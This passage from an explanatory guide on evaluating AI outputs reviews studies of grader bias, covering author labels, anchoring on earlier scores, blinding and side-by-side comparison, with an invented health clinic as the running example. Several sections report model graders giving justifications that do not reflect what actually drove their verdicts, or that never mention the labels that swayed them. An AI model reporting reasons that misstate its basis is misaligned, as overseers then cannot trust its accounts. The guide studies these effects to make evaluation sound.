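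Mistral's explanations were closer in meaning to a description of the label that the condition favoured than to a description of the other label about 43% of the time. The share was 25–35% for Llama and at most 10% for the other three graders. Labels may therefore have influenced some graders' explanations more than others', but even Mistral's were closer to the favoured label less than half the time.

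Two further tests give the clearest warning. One padded a summary with redundant text, and the other made the summary's tone more assertive without changing the facts. The table shows how far verdicts shifted toward the altered summary and how many explanations reflected the change in length or tone.

| Protocol | Shift, padded text | Shift, assertive tone | Explanations affected, padded text | Explanations affected, assertive tone |
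|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4–11 points | 4–11 points | 30–55% | 48–67% |
| Criterion-guided | 9–14 points | 8–14 points | 48–70% | 50–70% |
| Evidence locked | 0–2 points | 0–2 points | 15–26% | 18–26% |

Criterion-guided reasoning did worse than the plain protocol on both tests, although one of its four criteria was conciseness, which should have counted against padding. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone gets too much credit on criteria such as fluency. More generally, a list of criteria gives a grader more headings under which to praise superficial features. The grader can call padding "completeness" or a confident tone "accuracy" and produce an explanation that looks more thorough than one written without the list.

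Tapwal and colleagues describe the criterion-guided protocol as requiring notes and scores before the verdict, but the prompt they print asks for a verdict followed by an explanation. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether reasons should come first, and it does not show that reasoning before the verdict makes graders worse.

The study also covers only summaries, uses models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs. Large differences, such as 78% against 5%, are unlikely to be chance, but the gap between the plain and criterion-guided protocols in the padding and tone tests is much smaller. The results support locking evidence as a cautious practice, especially where an irrelevant cue might influence the grader, but they don't show that it makes scores more accurate.

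### Specific reasons for correct verdicts

Another way to test justifications is to plant a known error and check whether the grader mentions it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, using pairs of answers to questions in fields such as medicine, law and mathematics. One answer was correct and the other contained a planted error, which might be an invented fact, reversed logic, an exaggerated claim or a missing condition. Seven model graders, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote two to four sentences of reasons and then chose the better answer.

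The researchers sampled 100 correct verdicts from each grader and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, check the justifications. A justification passed only if it identified the planted error, so "Answer A is more accurate" failed, as did a complaint about something else. Of the 700 justifications, 622 (89%) passed. A person then reviewed all 78 that failed and decided that 10 had identified the error after all, which would raise the figure to about 90%.

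When these graders were right, they could usually give a specific and relevant reason. On a harder set of questions, the share of correct judgments for which they gave such a reason ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures come from few cases, and the confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%, so they are too uncertain to rank the graders.

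The figures also leave out wrong verdicts, which matters if a grader is often wrong. On the harder set, GPT-4o-mini gave a good reason for an estimated 75% of its correct verdicts. But it was correct so rarely that it gave both a correct verdict and a good reason on only about 20% of items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on about 77%.

A reviewer who uses notes to catch mistakes also needs to know how often wrong verdicts come with specific reasons. Suppose a grader judges 100 of the clinic's answers, gets 80 right, and gives a specific reason for 90% of the correct verdicts. The reviewer accepts only verdicts that have a specific reason.

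| Invented example | Correct verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Share of accepted verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of wrong verdicts have a specific reason | 72 | 4 | 95% |
| 80% of wrong verdicts have a specific reason | 72 | 16 | 82% |

The notes are a useful filter in the first case, but in the second they raise accuracy by only two points over accepting everything. Li, Liu and colleagues checked reasons only for correct verdicts, so the clinic can't tell from their result which case it is in.

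A grader can also name the right error without giving a faithful justification. It might prefer an answer because it is longer, then notice the error in the other answer while writing its reasons. The justification would be relevant and true but would not describe what first led the grader to prefer the longer answer.

### Whether the quoted evidence mattered

One way to test faithfulness is to remove the evidence. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) applied this idea to a small language model that predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Two extraction methods selected snippets of the case that seemed to account for the model's prediction, since the model did not write justifications itself.

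The researchers measured two things. Sufficiency is high if the model stays about as confident when it sees only the snippets. Comprehensiveness is high if its confidence falls when the snippets are missing:

sufficiency = 1 − (confidence on the full text − confidence on the snippets alone)

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the snippets

In both formulas, a negative difference counts as zero. If the model is 90% confident on a full case, 80% confident on the snippets alone and 30% confident without them, sufficiency is 0.9 and comprehensiveness is 0.6. The researchers also adjusted both measures for what the model does with an empty text.

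On the adjusted measures, the better method, MaRC, scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random snippets. MaRC's snippets affected the prediction, but a legal expert who read the snippets from ten cases found that in seven they neither supported a finding of violation nor gave enough information to reach one. Many were sentence fragments, dates or section numbers. The expert reviewed only ten cases, and extracted snippets are not the same as written notes, but the study shows why a note should both identify what affected the verdict and give a reason that an expert would accept.

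The clinic can adapt the removal test to its own notes. Suppose the grader marks an answer down for inventing a "two-hour rule". The clinic deletes the sentence stating the rule and has the grader score the answer again. If the grader still reports an invented fact, either the answer contains another one or the quoted sentence was not the real reason. If the grader marks an answer down for omitting a dose, the clinic can add the dose and have the answer scored again. One such test proves little, since graders vary between runs and an edit may affect other criteria. If removing the quoted evidence rarely changes the verdict over many answers, the clinic should stop treating that grader's notes as explanations.

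### Readers who trust the note

A reviewer who reads the note before the answer could be anchored by it, just as an earlier score can anchor a reviewer. The check by Li, Liu and colleagues has this weakness. The person who reviewed the reasons could see the model's verdict on each one, and the researchers acknowledge that this favours agreement. The person and the model agreed on 92% of the 120 reasons, and the researchers treat the kappa of 0.83 as an upper limit.

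Omissions are a particular risk. If an answer leaves out a dangerous side effect and the grader doesn't notice, the grader's note won't mention it either. A reviewer can then find every sentence of the note accurate and still approve a bad answer. Long, detailed notes may make this more likely, because checking them feels like checking the answer.

Having another model check the notes saves time, but the reliability of the check depends on the question. In the planted-error study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an easy task because it knew which error to look for. In the legal study, three open models had to judge whether snippets gave enough information to find a violation. Without examples, their agreement with the legal expert (kappa) ranged from −0.03 to 0.40, though these estimates are imprecise because there were only 30 sets of snippets. The clinic could reasonably use a model to check whether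 a note mentions a known fault. A doctor should decide whether the reasons are medically sufficient, and should read the answer and form a view before opening the note.

### A poor note and a good one

The answer that scored 0.30 earlier shows the difference. A poor note on it might read:

> *Invented example:* "Fairly helpful and easy to follow, with some good safety advice, but not completely reliable. Score: 0.30."

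A reviewer can't check this note because it doesn't identify what is unreliable or which criteria the answer failed. It would fit a score of 0.70 just as well, and it could describe hundreds of other answers.

A good note records the evidence for each criterion:

| Criterion (invented example) | Evidence from the answer | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the interaction | "The first medicine makes the second one stronger." | Agrees with the product information | True |
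| States the maximum dose | None found. Closest passage: "Take both as directed." | Gives no amount | False |
| Says when to seek care | "Call your doctor if you feel dizzy." | Mentions dizziness but no emergency signs. The criterion doesn't require them, so this counts as met. Flag for review. | True |
| Invents a fact | "Always follow the two-hour rule." | Neither medicine's product information supports this | True |

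The second row deals with a common difficulty, which is that a scorer can't quote missing text. Recording the closest passage shows that the scorer looked for a dose and lets a reviewer check whether the passage should have counted. The third row shows a possible gap in the rubric. If several notes contain the same doubt, the clinic should decide whether "when to seek care" includes emergencies, just as the Bar Council should decide how much a missing citation lowers the score.

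### Recording evidence, scores and changes

The clinic can turn these lessons into a fixed procedure:

1. **Quote the evidence.** For each criterion, the scorer copies the relevant words from the answer, or writes "none found" with the closest passage. It gives no verdicts yet.
2. **Lock the notes.** The clinic saves them with the time, the rubric version and the scorer's identity. For a model grader, a program also checks that every quotation really appears in the answer.
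3. **Score from the notes.** The scorer gives each verdict using only the rubric and the saved evidence, and a program calculates the total.
4. **Keep the original.** If the scorer or a reviewer later finds a mistake, they add a new entry and leave the old note and score in place.
5. **Log every change.** Each new entry records who made the change, when, which verdict changed, the new evidence and what the person knew about the system at the time.

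The third step has a drawback. If the scorer overlooks a passage while collecting evidence, a score based only on the notes won't reflect it. The scorer should be able to go back to the answer, but should log any correction so that readers can tell which evidence came before the score and which came after. The procedure also takes more than one call for each answer. Tapwal and colleagues expect the extra cost to be modest but did not measure it.

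Suppose a doctor reviews the answer above and finds the two-hour rule in newly updated product information. The log would then contain two entries:

| Invented example | Made by | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | Model grader | 0.30 | Original note |
| Entry 2 | Doctor | 0.70 | "Invents a fact" changed to false. The updated product information contains the rule. |

If the doctor had replaced the old note, nobody could tell that the grader had used outdated information, and the clinic might not think to check the grader's other verdicts about the same medicines.

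The log can also reveal a bias in the corrections. Suppose reviewers make nine such changes, seven for System B and two for System A, and each adds 0.40 to an answer's score. Over 40 questions, System B's average rises by 0.07 and System A's by 0.02. That moves the comparison by 0.05 in System B's favour, more than the 0.02 that separated the systems in one version of the penalty example. Every correction might be right, but reviewers may have looked harder for scoring mistakes that hurt System B. The clinic should have them review both systems' answers to the same questions and log every review, including those that change nothing.

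## What the scorer should not see

Blinding hides from the scorer any fact that should not affect the score. For example, reviewers who don't know which answers are System B's can't look harder for scoring mistakes that hurt it. The system's name is the most obvious fact to hide, but a file name or a remark in a meeting can identify the system just as well.

| What reaches the scorer | How it could shift the score | When the shift is differential |
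|---|---|---|
| The system's name | The scorer favours one developer, or trusts a person's text more than a machine's | Nearly always, since the names differ |
| Its reputation or price | The scorer expects good work and reads unclear passages generously | When one system is better known or more expensive |
| The hypothesis | The scorer looks for reasons to confirm what the clinic hopes to find | Nearly always, since a hypothesis usually has a favourite |
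| An earlier score | The scorer starts from that number and moves too little | When the first scorer leaned toward one system, or only one system's answers carry scores |
| A colleague's notes | The scorer sees the faults in the notes and misses the rest | When the notes are harsher or more thorough about one system |

Earlier scores can bias a second scorer even when every answer has one, a risk that is easy to overlook because the scores seem harmless. In the invented clinic's first example, the scorer gave System A an average of 6.8 and System B 7.0, when the correct averages were 7.6 and 7.2. Suppose a second scorer, who would have got both averages right, sees those scores and moves a quarter of the way toward them. The new averages are 7.40 and 7.15. System A's lead shrinks from 0.40 to 0.25, while the two scorers appear to agree more than they would have if they had worked independently.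 If the second scorer moves more than two-thirds of the way, System B takes the lead.

### Names and origins

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) measured how authorship labels affect literary judgments. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial anecdote in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. 556 people and 13 language models chose which passage in each pair matched the style better. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

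| | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

When the label credited a human rather than GPT-4, people chose GPT-4's passage 13.7 percentage points more often, and models chose it 34.3 points more often. The models' result was similar with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), however, reports that source cues biased people more than models in judgments of fallacies.

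For the clinic, the label "written by AI" would apply to both systems, so it might affect their scores about equally. If the clinic compared a system with its own nurses, the label would affect the two sets of scores differently.

The name of the AI system credited with an output can affect how a scorer judges it. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write 30 short blog posts and judge them under true names, false names and no names. Claude chose its own posts as best 47% of the time without names, 60% with true names, 54% when its posts carried ChatGPT's name and 18% when they carried Gemini's. The names on the rival posts changed too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of one label. The experiment also used only ten titles, and the paper gives no confidence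 intervals.

A label can bias scores even when it doesn't name a specific author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models score sets of story ingredients labelled either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The same set scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as the grader's own. All ten models showed this preference, but in different ways. GPT-5.5 marked down work labelled as another model's, while Claude Opus 4.7 marked up work labelled as its own. With research proposals, labelling the work as the grader's own raised overall scores by only 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

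*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found an even smaller label effect: crediting a statement to "a person" or "an LLM" shifted models' average agreement with it by less than 1%. Effect sizes probably vary partly because some experiments asked for ratings and others for a choice. A slight preference changes a rating only slightly, but it can decide the choice between two nearly equal texts. In an experiment by Saraf and colleagues that used both methods, false names moved ratings by up to 12 points out of 100 and votes by up to 50.

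*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that graders' justifications almost never mention the labels, so the clinic can't rely on scorer notes to reveal this kind of leak.

### Expectations about a system

A system's reputation can affect people who then use it for themselves. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six GPT or Claude models on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a job-related message and inventing funny acronyms. Each person first read a page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. The page described the model they would actually use for a third of the people, a stronger model from the same family for another third, and a weaker one for the rest.

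Before the tasks, people who had read about a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read about a weaker one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain, because the main text reports a significance test only for the gap before use.

The real model's capability affected the quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, but the description had no clear effect. How well people performed didn't predict how their opinion of the model changed, but two other things did: whether the model had met their expectations and how much their confidence in working with it had grown. Part of that link is unsurprising, since someone who has just said a model fell short will probably rate it lower a few minutes later.

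These were general impressions of a model, and they are less likely to affect a doctor who scores one answer against four criteria. The clinic should worry more about a patient survey. If patients read an enthusiastic announcement about System A and nothing about System B, their ratings will partly reflect the announcement. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the system's identity or measuring expectations beforehand and adjusting for them. Their page didn't show a price, so the study offers no direct evidence on whether people rate an expensive system more favorably.

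### Earlier scores shown to model graders

A model grader often sees an earlier score by accident. A program may send a weak answer back for revision, then paste its whole record, including the old score, into the next grading prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how this affects the new score.

They prepared 20 answers of moderate to good quality, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight models scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

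- The prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric.
- The prompt also said that the answer was a revision.
- The prompt also gave an attempt number and an earlier score.

The earlier score was a random number from 0 to just under 4, because only failed answers come back in such a workflow. The prompt presented this score to the graders as real. The answers were the same in all three conditions, so an independent grader should have given the same average score in each. Each model scored each answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperature settings. Of the 192,000 attempts, 185,271 produced a valid score.

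The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Grader | Shift in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 points |
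| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 points |

Seven of the eight models scored lower, two of them only slightly. The two increases in pass rate could be chance. The drop averaged about 0.3 points for creative writing, factual questions and summaries, but only 0.05 for code review. It also appeared among answers that had averaged between 3 and 4.5 without the extra information, so it didn't occur only because near-perfect scores had little room to rise.

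The number of calls makes the averages for these 20 answers precise but doesn't make the answers more representative, so the intervals treat the 20 tasks as the sample. None of the eight graders is among today's leading models, so a team with a newer grader should run its own test.

In practice, this shift is likely to affect some systems more than others. Suppose the invented clinic sends System B's answers back for one revision and pastes the old scores into the second grading prompt, while System A's answers are graded without any earlier scores. If System B's revised answers are 0.3 points better than System A's, a grader that shifts scores down by 0.7 will put them 0.4 points behind.

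### Whether the number itself matters

The experiment doesn't show that the earlier score itself caused the drop. The third condition also added an attempt number and changed the layout, and simply saying that an answer is a revision may lower scores. Separating these effects would take a prompt with the same layout and an irrelevant number. Every earlier score was a failing one, so the grader may also have been reacting to the fact that the answer had failed rather than to how low it scored. The experiment also doesn't show whether a high earlier score would raise the new one.

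Two closer tests of GPT-4.1 gave different results. For one creative-writing answer, the average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and to 4.36 when the prompt also gave an earlier score. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, which suggests that GPT-4.1 was reacting to being told of an earlier failure rather than to the size of the score. For one summary, though, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27, as ordinary anchoring would predict.

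Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each item as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those 222 when it judged them without seeing the older model's label. Telling it that this was a re-evaluation made little difference (23.0%), but it corrected only 11.3% when the prompt included the older model's wrong label.

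The other 219 items provide better evidence that the content of an earlier verdict matters. For these, the older model had been right, and the researchers presented one of the two wrong labels, chosen at random, as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Its use of the planted label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%, while the remaining share, which should be the other wrong label, hardly changed (from 12.3% to 12.8%). An attempt number or a new layout might make a grader less accurate, but neither could make it favor the planted label over the other wrong one.

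### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

The simplest remedy is to tell the grader to ignore the earlier score. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this, and separately tried asking the grader to analyse each criterion before scoring. They ran the numerical test with GPT-4.1 on a single summary.

| Instruction | Without earlier score | With earlier score | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
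| Analyse step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Ignore earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The warning raised the score by about as much when there was no earlier score to ignore, so the scores in the third column alone don't show that it recovered about half of the loss. A team that tests a remedy has to run it with and without the leak.

The warning stopped the grader from following the size of the earlier score, so a 3.9 no longer led to a higher score than a 1.0, but the grader still marked the answer down. The warning mentions prior scores and revisions, so it may have led the grader to treat the answer as one that had failed before.

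Step-by-step reasoning may have failed because the grader reads the earlier score before it starts to reason, and can then look for faults that would justify a low score. Consistent with this, the grader followed the size of the earlier number almost twice as closely when it reasoned first. The experiment doesn't test either explanation, and one summary with one grader is limited evidence for both.

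On the compliance items with a planted wrong label, the warning worked better. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% both with and without the label, although the true change could be up to about five points either way. With step-by-step reasoning, the label still lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, which isn't clearly different from the 7.8-point drop with no instruction.

The warning may stop a grader from using the content of an earlier verdict but not from reacting to its presence. This is a guess, but it would explain both results, because most of the harm in the compliance task came from copying the label, whereas a numerical score can fall without the grader copying anything. Even for labels, the warning didn't fully prevent the harm. On items the older model had got wrong, GPT-4.1 with the warning corrected 29.7% without the old label and 22.5% with it. Removing the earlier verdict from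 the prompt is safer than asking the grader to ignore it.

### Earlier scores shown to people

In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) had 77 crowd workers rate chatbot replies for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. Some workers saw a reference reply with a stated value of 100 for each quality.

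Workers who saw the reference gave higher ratings. When they rated coherence and readability on one screen, the average was 72.9 with the reference and 58.9 without it. On separate screens, it was 69.0 and 61.3. The reference also made workers more consistent with one another when they rated both qualities on one screen. On separate screens, it made them much more consistent on coherence (the intraclass correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.73) but slightly less consistent on readability.

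Santhanam and colleagues can't say whether the number or the text of the reference caused the shift. Some of the shift may not be bias. On a scale with no fixed top, one person's 60 can mean the same as another's 90, and a reference worth 100 gives everyone a common unit. Nobody knew the replies' true quality, so the higher consistency could come from better measurement or from a shared pull toward 100. Scorers compared all the replies with the same reference, so the pull could be fairly uniform and might not change the ranking.

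Peer review offers a different test, because reviewers often score a paper, read the authors' reply and then can revise their scores. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial in which 108 computer scientists, mostly PhD students, each reviewed the same invented paper. Half saw an animated main figure that showed a large improvement, while the rest saw the animation apparently frozen on a frame that showed almost none. After the second group submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, showed them the working figure and let them revise. This gave reviewers no reason to hold the problem against the authors, as they might have done with a real mistake.

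| | Frozen figure, first score | Frozen figure, revised score | Working figure from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who had seen the working figure all along, but this is fairly weak evidence that reviewers don't anchor. The frozen figure had lowered the overall score by only 0.52 points, and revision recovered 0.39 of that. Scores also varied more than the researchers had planned for, so the trial could easily have missed a real shortfall of 0.13 points. The 13 least confident reviewers in the revising group ended about half a point below their counterparts, which may be chance in so small a group.

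The trial is also a good example of hiding a hypothesis. Reviewers who knew the study was about anchoring might have revised more than usual, so Liu and colleagues told them it was about animated figures. When asked at the end whether they suspected a deception, none of the reviewers identified the real purpose.

### When an earlier score is useful

These experiments gave people and models very different information. The peer reviewers had their own scores in front of them and received clear evidence about what had lowered them. The model graders received someone else's score with no reasons and no new evidence. The crowd workers had little except the reference to help them decide how large their numbers should be. Even among peer reviewers, the effect of other people's scores is unclear. Liu and colleagues cite one experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing those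 of fictitious colleagues, and a large trial that found no herding in reviewers' discussions.

It isn't foolish to move toward another scorer's honest judgment, because a competent colleague's score is evidence about the answer. The trouble is that the second score then stops being a separate measurement. Suppose two scorers are equally noisy and independent, each with an error variance of σ². The average of their scores has a variance of σ²/2. If the second scorer instead moves a fraction w of the way toward the first scorer's score, the average of the two recorded scores has a variance of

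(1 + w²) × σ²/2

If w is 0.5, the variance of the average is 25% higher than with independent scores, yet the two scores differ by only half as much. The clinic would see better agreement but have a less accurate average. The clinic does better to collect both scores blind and let a program combine them.

Seeing an earlier score is useful when the scorer isn't meant to provide a second independent measurement. New scorers can learn the scale from answers with agreed scores, provided those answers are not part of the comparison. Kapetanovic and colleagues also note that seeing earlier scores can help people calibrate when individual ratings are noisy. When two blind scores differ widely, a third person who settles the disagreement should first form a view of the answer, then see both scores and the notes.

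Some teams save time by having a person check a model grader's verdicts. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns of a rubber-stamp effect, in which people who see a model's answer first tend to conform to it even when it is demonstrably wrong. It suggests comparing labels people assign unaided with labels they only verify, and rewarding checkers for finding the model's errors. The clinic could make this comparison on 20 answers by showing the grader's verdicts to only half of its doctors.

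### Blinding the scorers and checking that it worked

The clinic can blind its comparison in seven steps:

1. Give every answer a random code. Someone who does no scoring keeps the list that links codes to systems.
2. Remove the systems' names and telltale phrases such as "As your HealthPal assistant" (an invented name). Apply the same rules to both systems and log each change, but leave the medical content alone.
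3. Check everything around the answer, including file names, dates and page layout. For a model grader, search the complete prompt for system names, attempt numbers and old scores.
4. Shuffle the answers separately for each scorer, so that one system's answers don't all arrive when the scorer is tired.
5. Withhold earlier scores, colleagues' notes, prices and any hint of which system the clinic hopes will win. Start each model-grader call without a history, since even another system's answer can influence the score.
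6. Lock the scores, then have each scorer guess which system wrote each answer and say what gave it away.
7. Open the list of codes only after reviewers have finished their corrections.

The guesses have to come after the scores, because a scorer who expects the question may start looking for clues. The clinic should then report how often each scorer guessed right. With 40 answers from each of two systems, someone who guesses at random will usually get between 31 and 49 of the 80 right.

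| Invented example | Correct guesses | Share | Main clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 43 of 80 | 54% | None |
| Doctor 2 | 62 of 80 | 78% | "One of them always ends with a bulleted summary" |

Doctor 1's result is consistent with chance, while Doctor 2 was largely unblinded. The clinic should publish both figures and show whether the winner changes without Doctor 2's scores.

The rate of correct guesses can be high even when no name or habit has leaked. If Doctor 2 expects System A to be better and credits it with every good answer, the guesses will beat chance whenever System A really is better. The clue behind a guess therefore matters, because "It sounded more competent" points to quality, while a bulleted summary points to a recognisable habit.

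Some habits that identify a model cannot be removed from its output. Chae and colleagues had models choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so only the choice of sentences could identify a model. A simple classifier still picked the right model out of ten 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A classifier with other examples to compare may find patterns that a scorer would miss, but some model graders can recognise their own text.

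Chae and colleagues had a separate model rewrite all their research proposals in one style. The clinic shouldn't copy this, because clarity is part of what its patients need and a rewrite could hide a real difference between the systems.

If blinding is incomplete, the clinic can still measure how much a leaked name would affect the scores. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes a test in which researchers attach labels for source or date to pairs of responses and see whether the verdicts change. The clinic could have its model grader score 20 spare answers three times: with no name, with System A's name and with System B's. It should also repeat the unnamed run to see how much the scores vary by chance. If adding a name changes the scores no more than repeating the run does, a few correct guesses about which system wrote an answer are little cause for concern. If System A's name adds half a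 point, the clinic can't trust a 0.4-point lead for System A when the grader may have identified the system.

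## Scoring each output before comparing systems

Even when the scorer doesn't know which system wrote which answer, the invented clinic still has to decide whether to show the scorer both answers to a question at once. In separate scoring, the scorer judges one answer without seeing the other, while in a side-by-side comparison, the scorer reads both and says which is better. The clinic can do both, but separate scoring should come first, because a scorer who has compared two answers can't go back to judging either one alone.

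The safer order has four steps:

1. Score every answer separately. A model grader gets one answer per call. A person gets the answers shuffled, with the two answers to each question far apart.
2. Freeze all 80 scores and the notes behind them.
3. Have a program match the codes to the systems and subtract System B's score from System A's on each question.
4. Only then look at the answers together, and record any new judgment as a second result.

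Scoring each output before comparing systems protects the scores from contrast effects, in which an average answer looks good beside a bad one and poor beside an excellent one. It also makes it harder to interpret a criterion in favour of a preferred system. Suppose the criterion is "States the maximum dose", and System A's answer gives the largest safe single dose while System B's gives the largest safe daily dose. A scorer who has read both and prefers A's can decide that a single dose is enough. A scorer who judges each answer separately must still interpret the ambiguous criterion, but without knowing which system the interpretation will help.

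Freezing the notes before any comparison also stops a scorer from searching the losing answer for faults to justify a choice already made.

### Joint evaluation and delayed verdicts

In 1996, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them would pay an average of $24 for the first or $20 for the second. People who saw both would pay $19 for the first and $27 for the second.

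Hsee's explanation was that some qualities are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a fault. When people see both dictionaries, they can compare the number of entries, and that difference matters more to them than the cover.

This result is as much a reason for caution about separate scoring as an argument for it, since most buyers would be better off with more entries. A health answer that lists three warning signs may look thorough until the scorer sees another that lists seven. The clinic can address this by naming the seven signs in the rubric, so that a scorer can see that four are missing without reading another system's answer.

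The idea of delaying the verdict comes from Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, who published the mediating assessments protocol in 2019. It adapts the structured job interview to business decisions such as acquisitions. The decision makers list the important assessments in advance, base each one on the facts, independently of the others, and discuss the overall decision only after completing them all.

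The protocol mainly separates the criteria, while the clinic's procedure also separates the competing answers. The protocol also allows comparison. A later version, in the 2021 book *Noise*, recommends judging recurring cases against a scale of known examples, much as a scorer might use answers with agreed scores.

### The case for comparing side by side

A clinic choosing between two systems has some reason to compare their answers directly instead of scoring them separately, since it has to make a comparison anyway. Direct comparison also doesn't need a stable scale, because a scorer who is harsh, or who becomes stricter during the afternoon, applies the same standard to both answers. Two answers that each deserve an 8 may still differ in a way that is obvious side by side.

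Louis Thurstone's 1927 method of comparative judgment assumes that people judge more reliably when they compare two things than when they rate each alone. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with professional translators in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. The translators evaluated ten pairs of translation systems, five from Chinese to English and five from English to German, in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations shown together, or said which of two was better without marking errors. The same three people judged a given translation in all three ways.

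| | One at a time | Errors marked side by side | Better one chosen side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

(Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha.)

The largest gain from showing translations together was in consistency. When the same error appeared in two translations, translators marked the same words in both 68% of the time for Chinese–English and 79% for English–German if they saw the translations together, compared with 27% and 45% if they worked on one at a time. A scorer who penalises a fault in one system but misses it in the other makes the comparison unfair by creating a false difference between them. This inconsistency also explains why working one at a time produced the fewest ties.

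The size of the benefit is uncertain because the translators did the separate marking in 2023 and the side-by-side work in 2024. Consistency also rose between translations that nobody had seen together, by about half as much as between those seen side by side. Song and colleagues suggest that side-by-side work sharpened the translators' standards in general, but another year of practice could have had the same effect. They acknowledge that the side-by-side methods did not significantly increase agreement among these experts.

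The choice of method made little difference to how systems ranked. All three methods put every Chinese–English pair of systems in the same order. One English–German pair switched order when the translators only chose the better translation, but that difference could easily be chance. Choosing detected some differences more clearly. For two Chinese–English pairs, marking errors one translation at a time gave differences that could be chance (p-values of 0.28 and 0.21), while choosing gave p-values below 0.001. Choosing also cost about a third less than marking errors this way.

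The study has one small check for contrast. GPT-4's German translations appeared beside those of two different systems, and their scores were almost the same both times (−0.29 and −0.31 on a normalised scale). But Song and colleagues had deliberately paired systems of similar quality, which left little room for contrast, so pairing GPT-4 with a weak system would have been a better test.

### Style in a close choice

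Seeing two answers together makes every difference between them more noticeable, including irrelevant ones. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured this using four open-weight models as graders and pairs of answers from MT-Bench. They recorded which answer each grader preferred. Then they rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to keep the facts and any mistakes, and had the grader judge again.

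The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time in side-by-side comparisons but only 9% of the time when the grader scored each answer separately. All three styles had similar effects.

Part of the reason is that comparing answers pushes graders to choose between near-equals. On another set of questions, both answers followed every required formatting rule, so the correct verdict was a tie. Graders gave both answers the same score in 85–93% of these pairs when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2–7% when comparing them side by side, even though the prompt offered that option.

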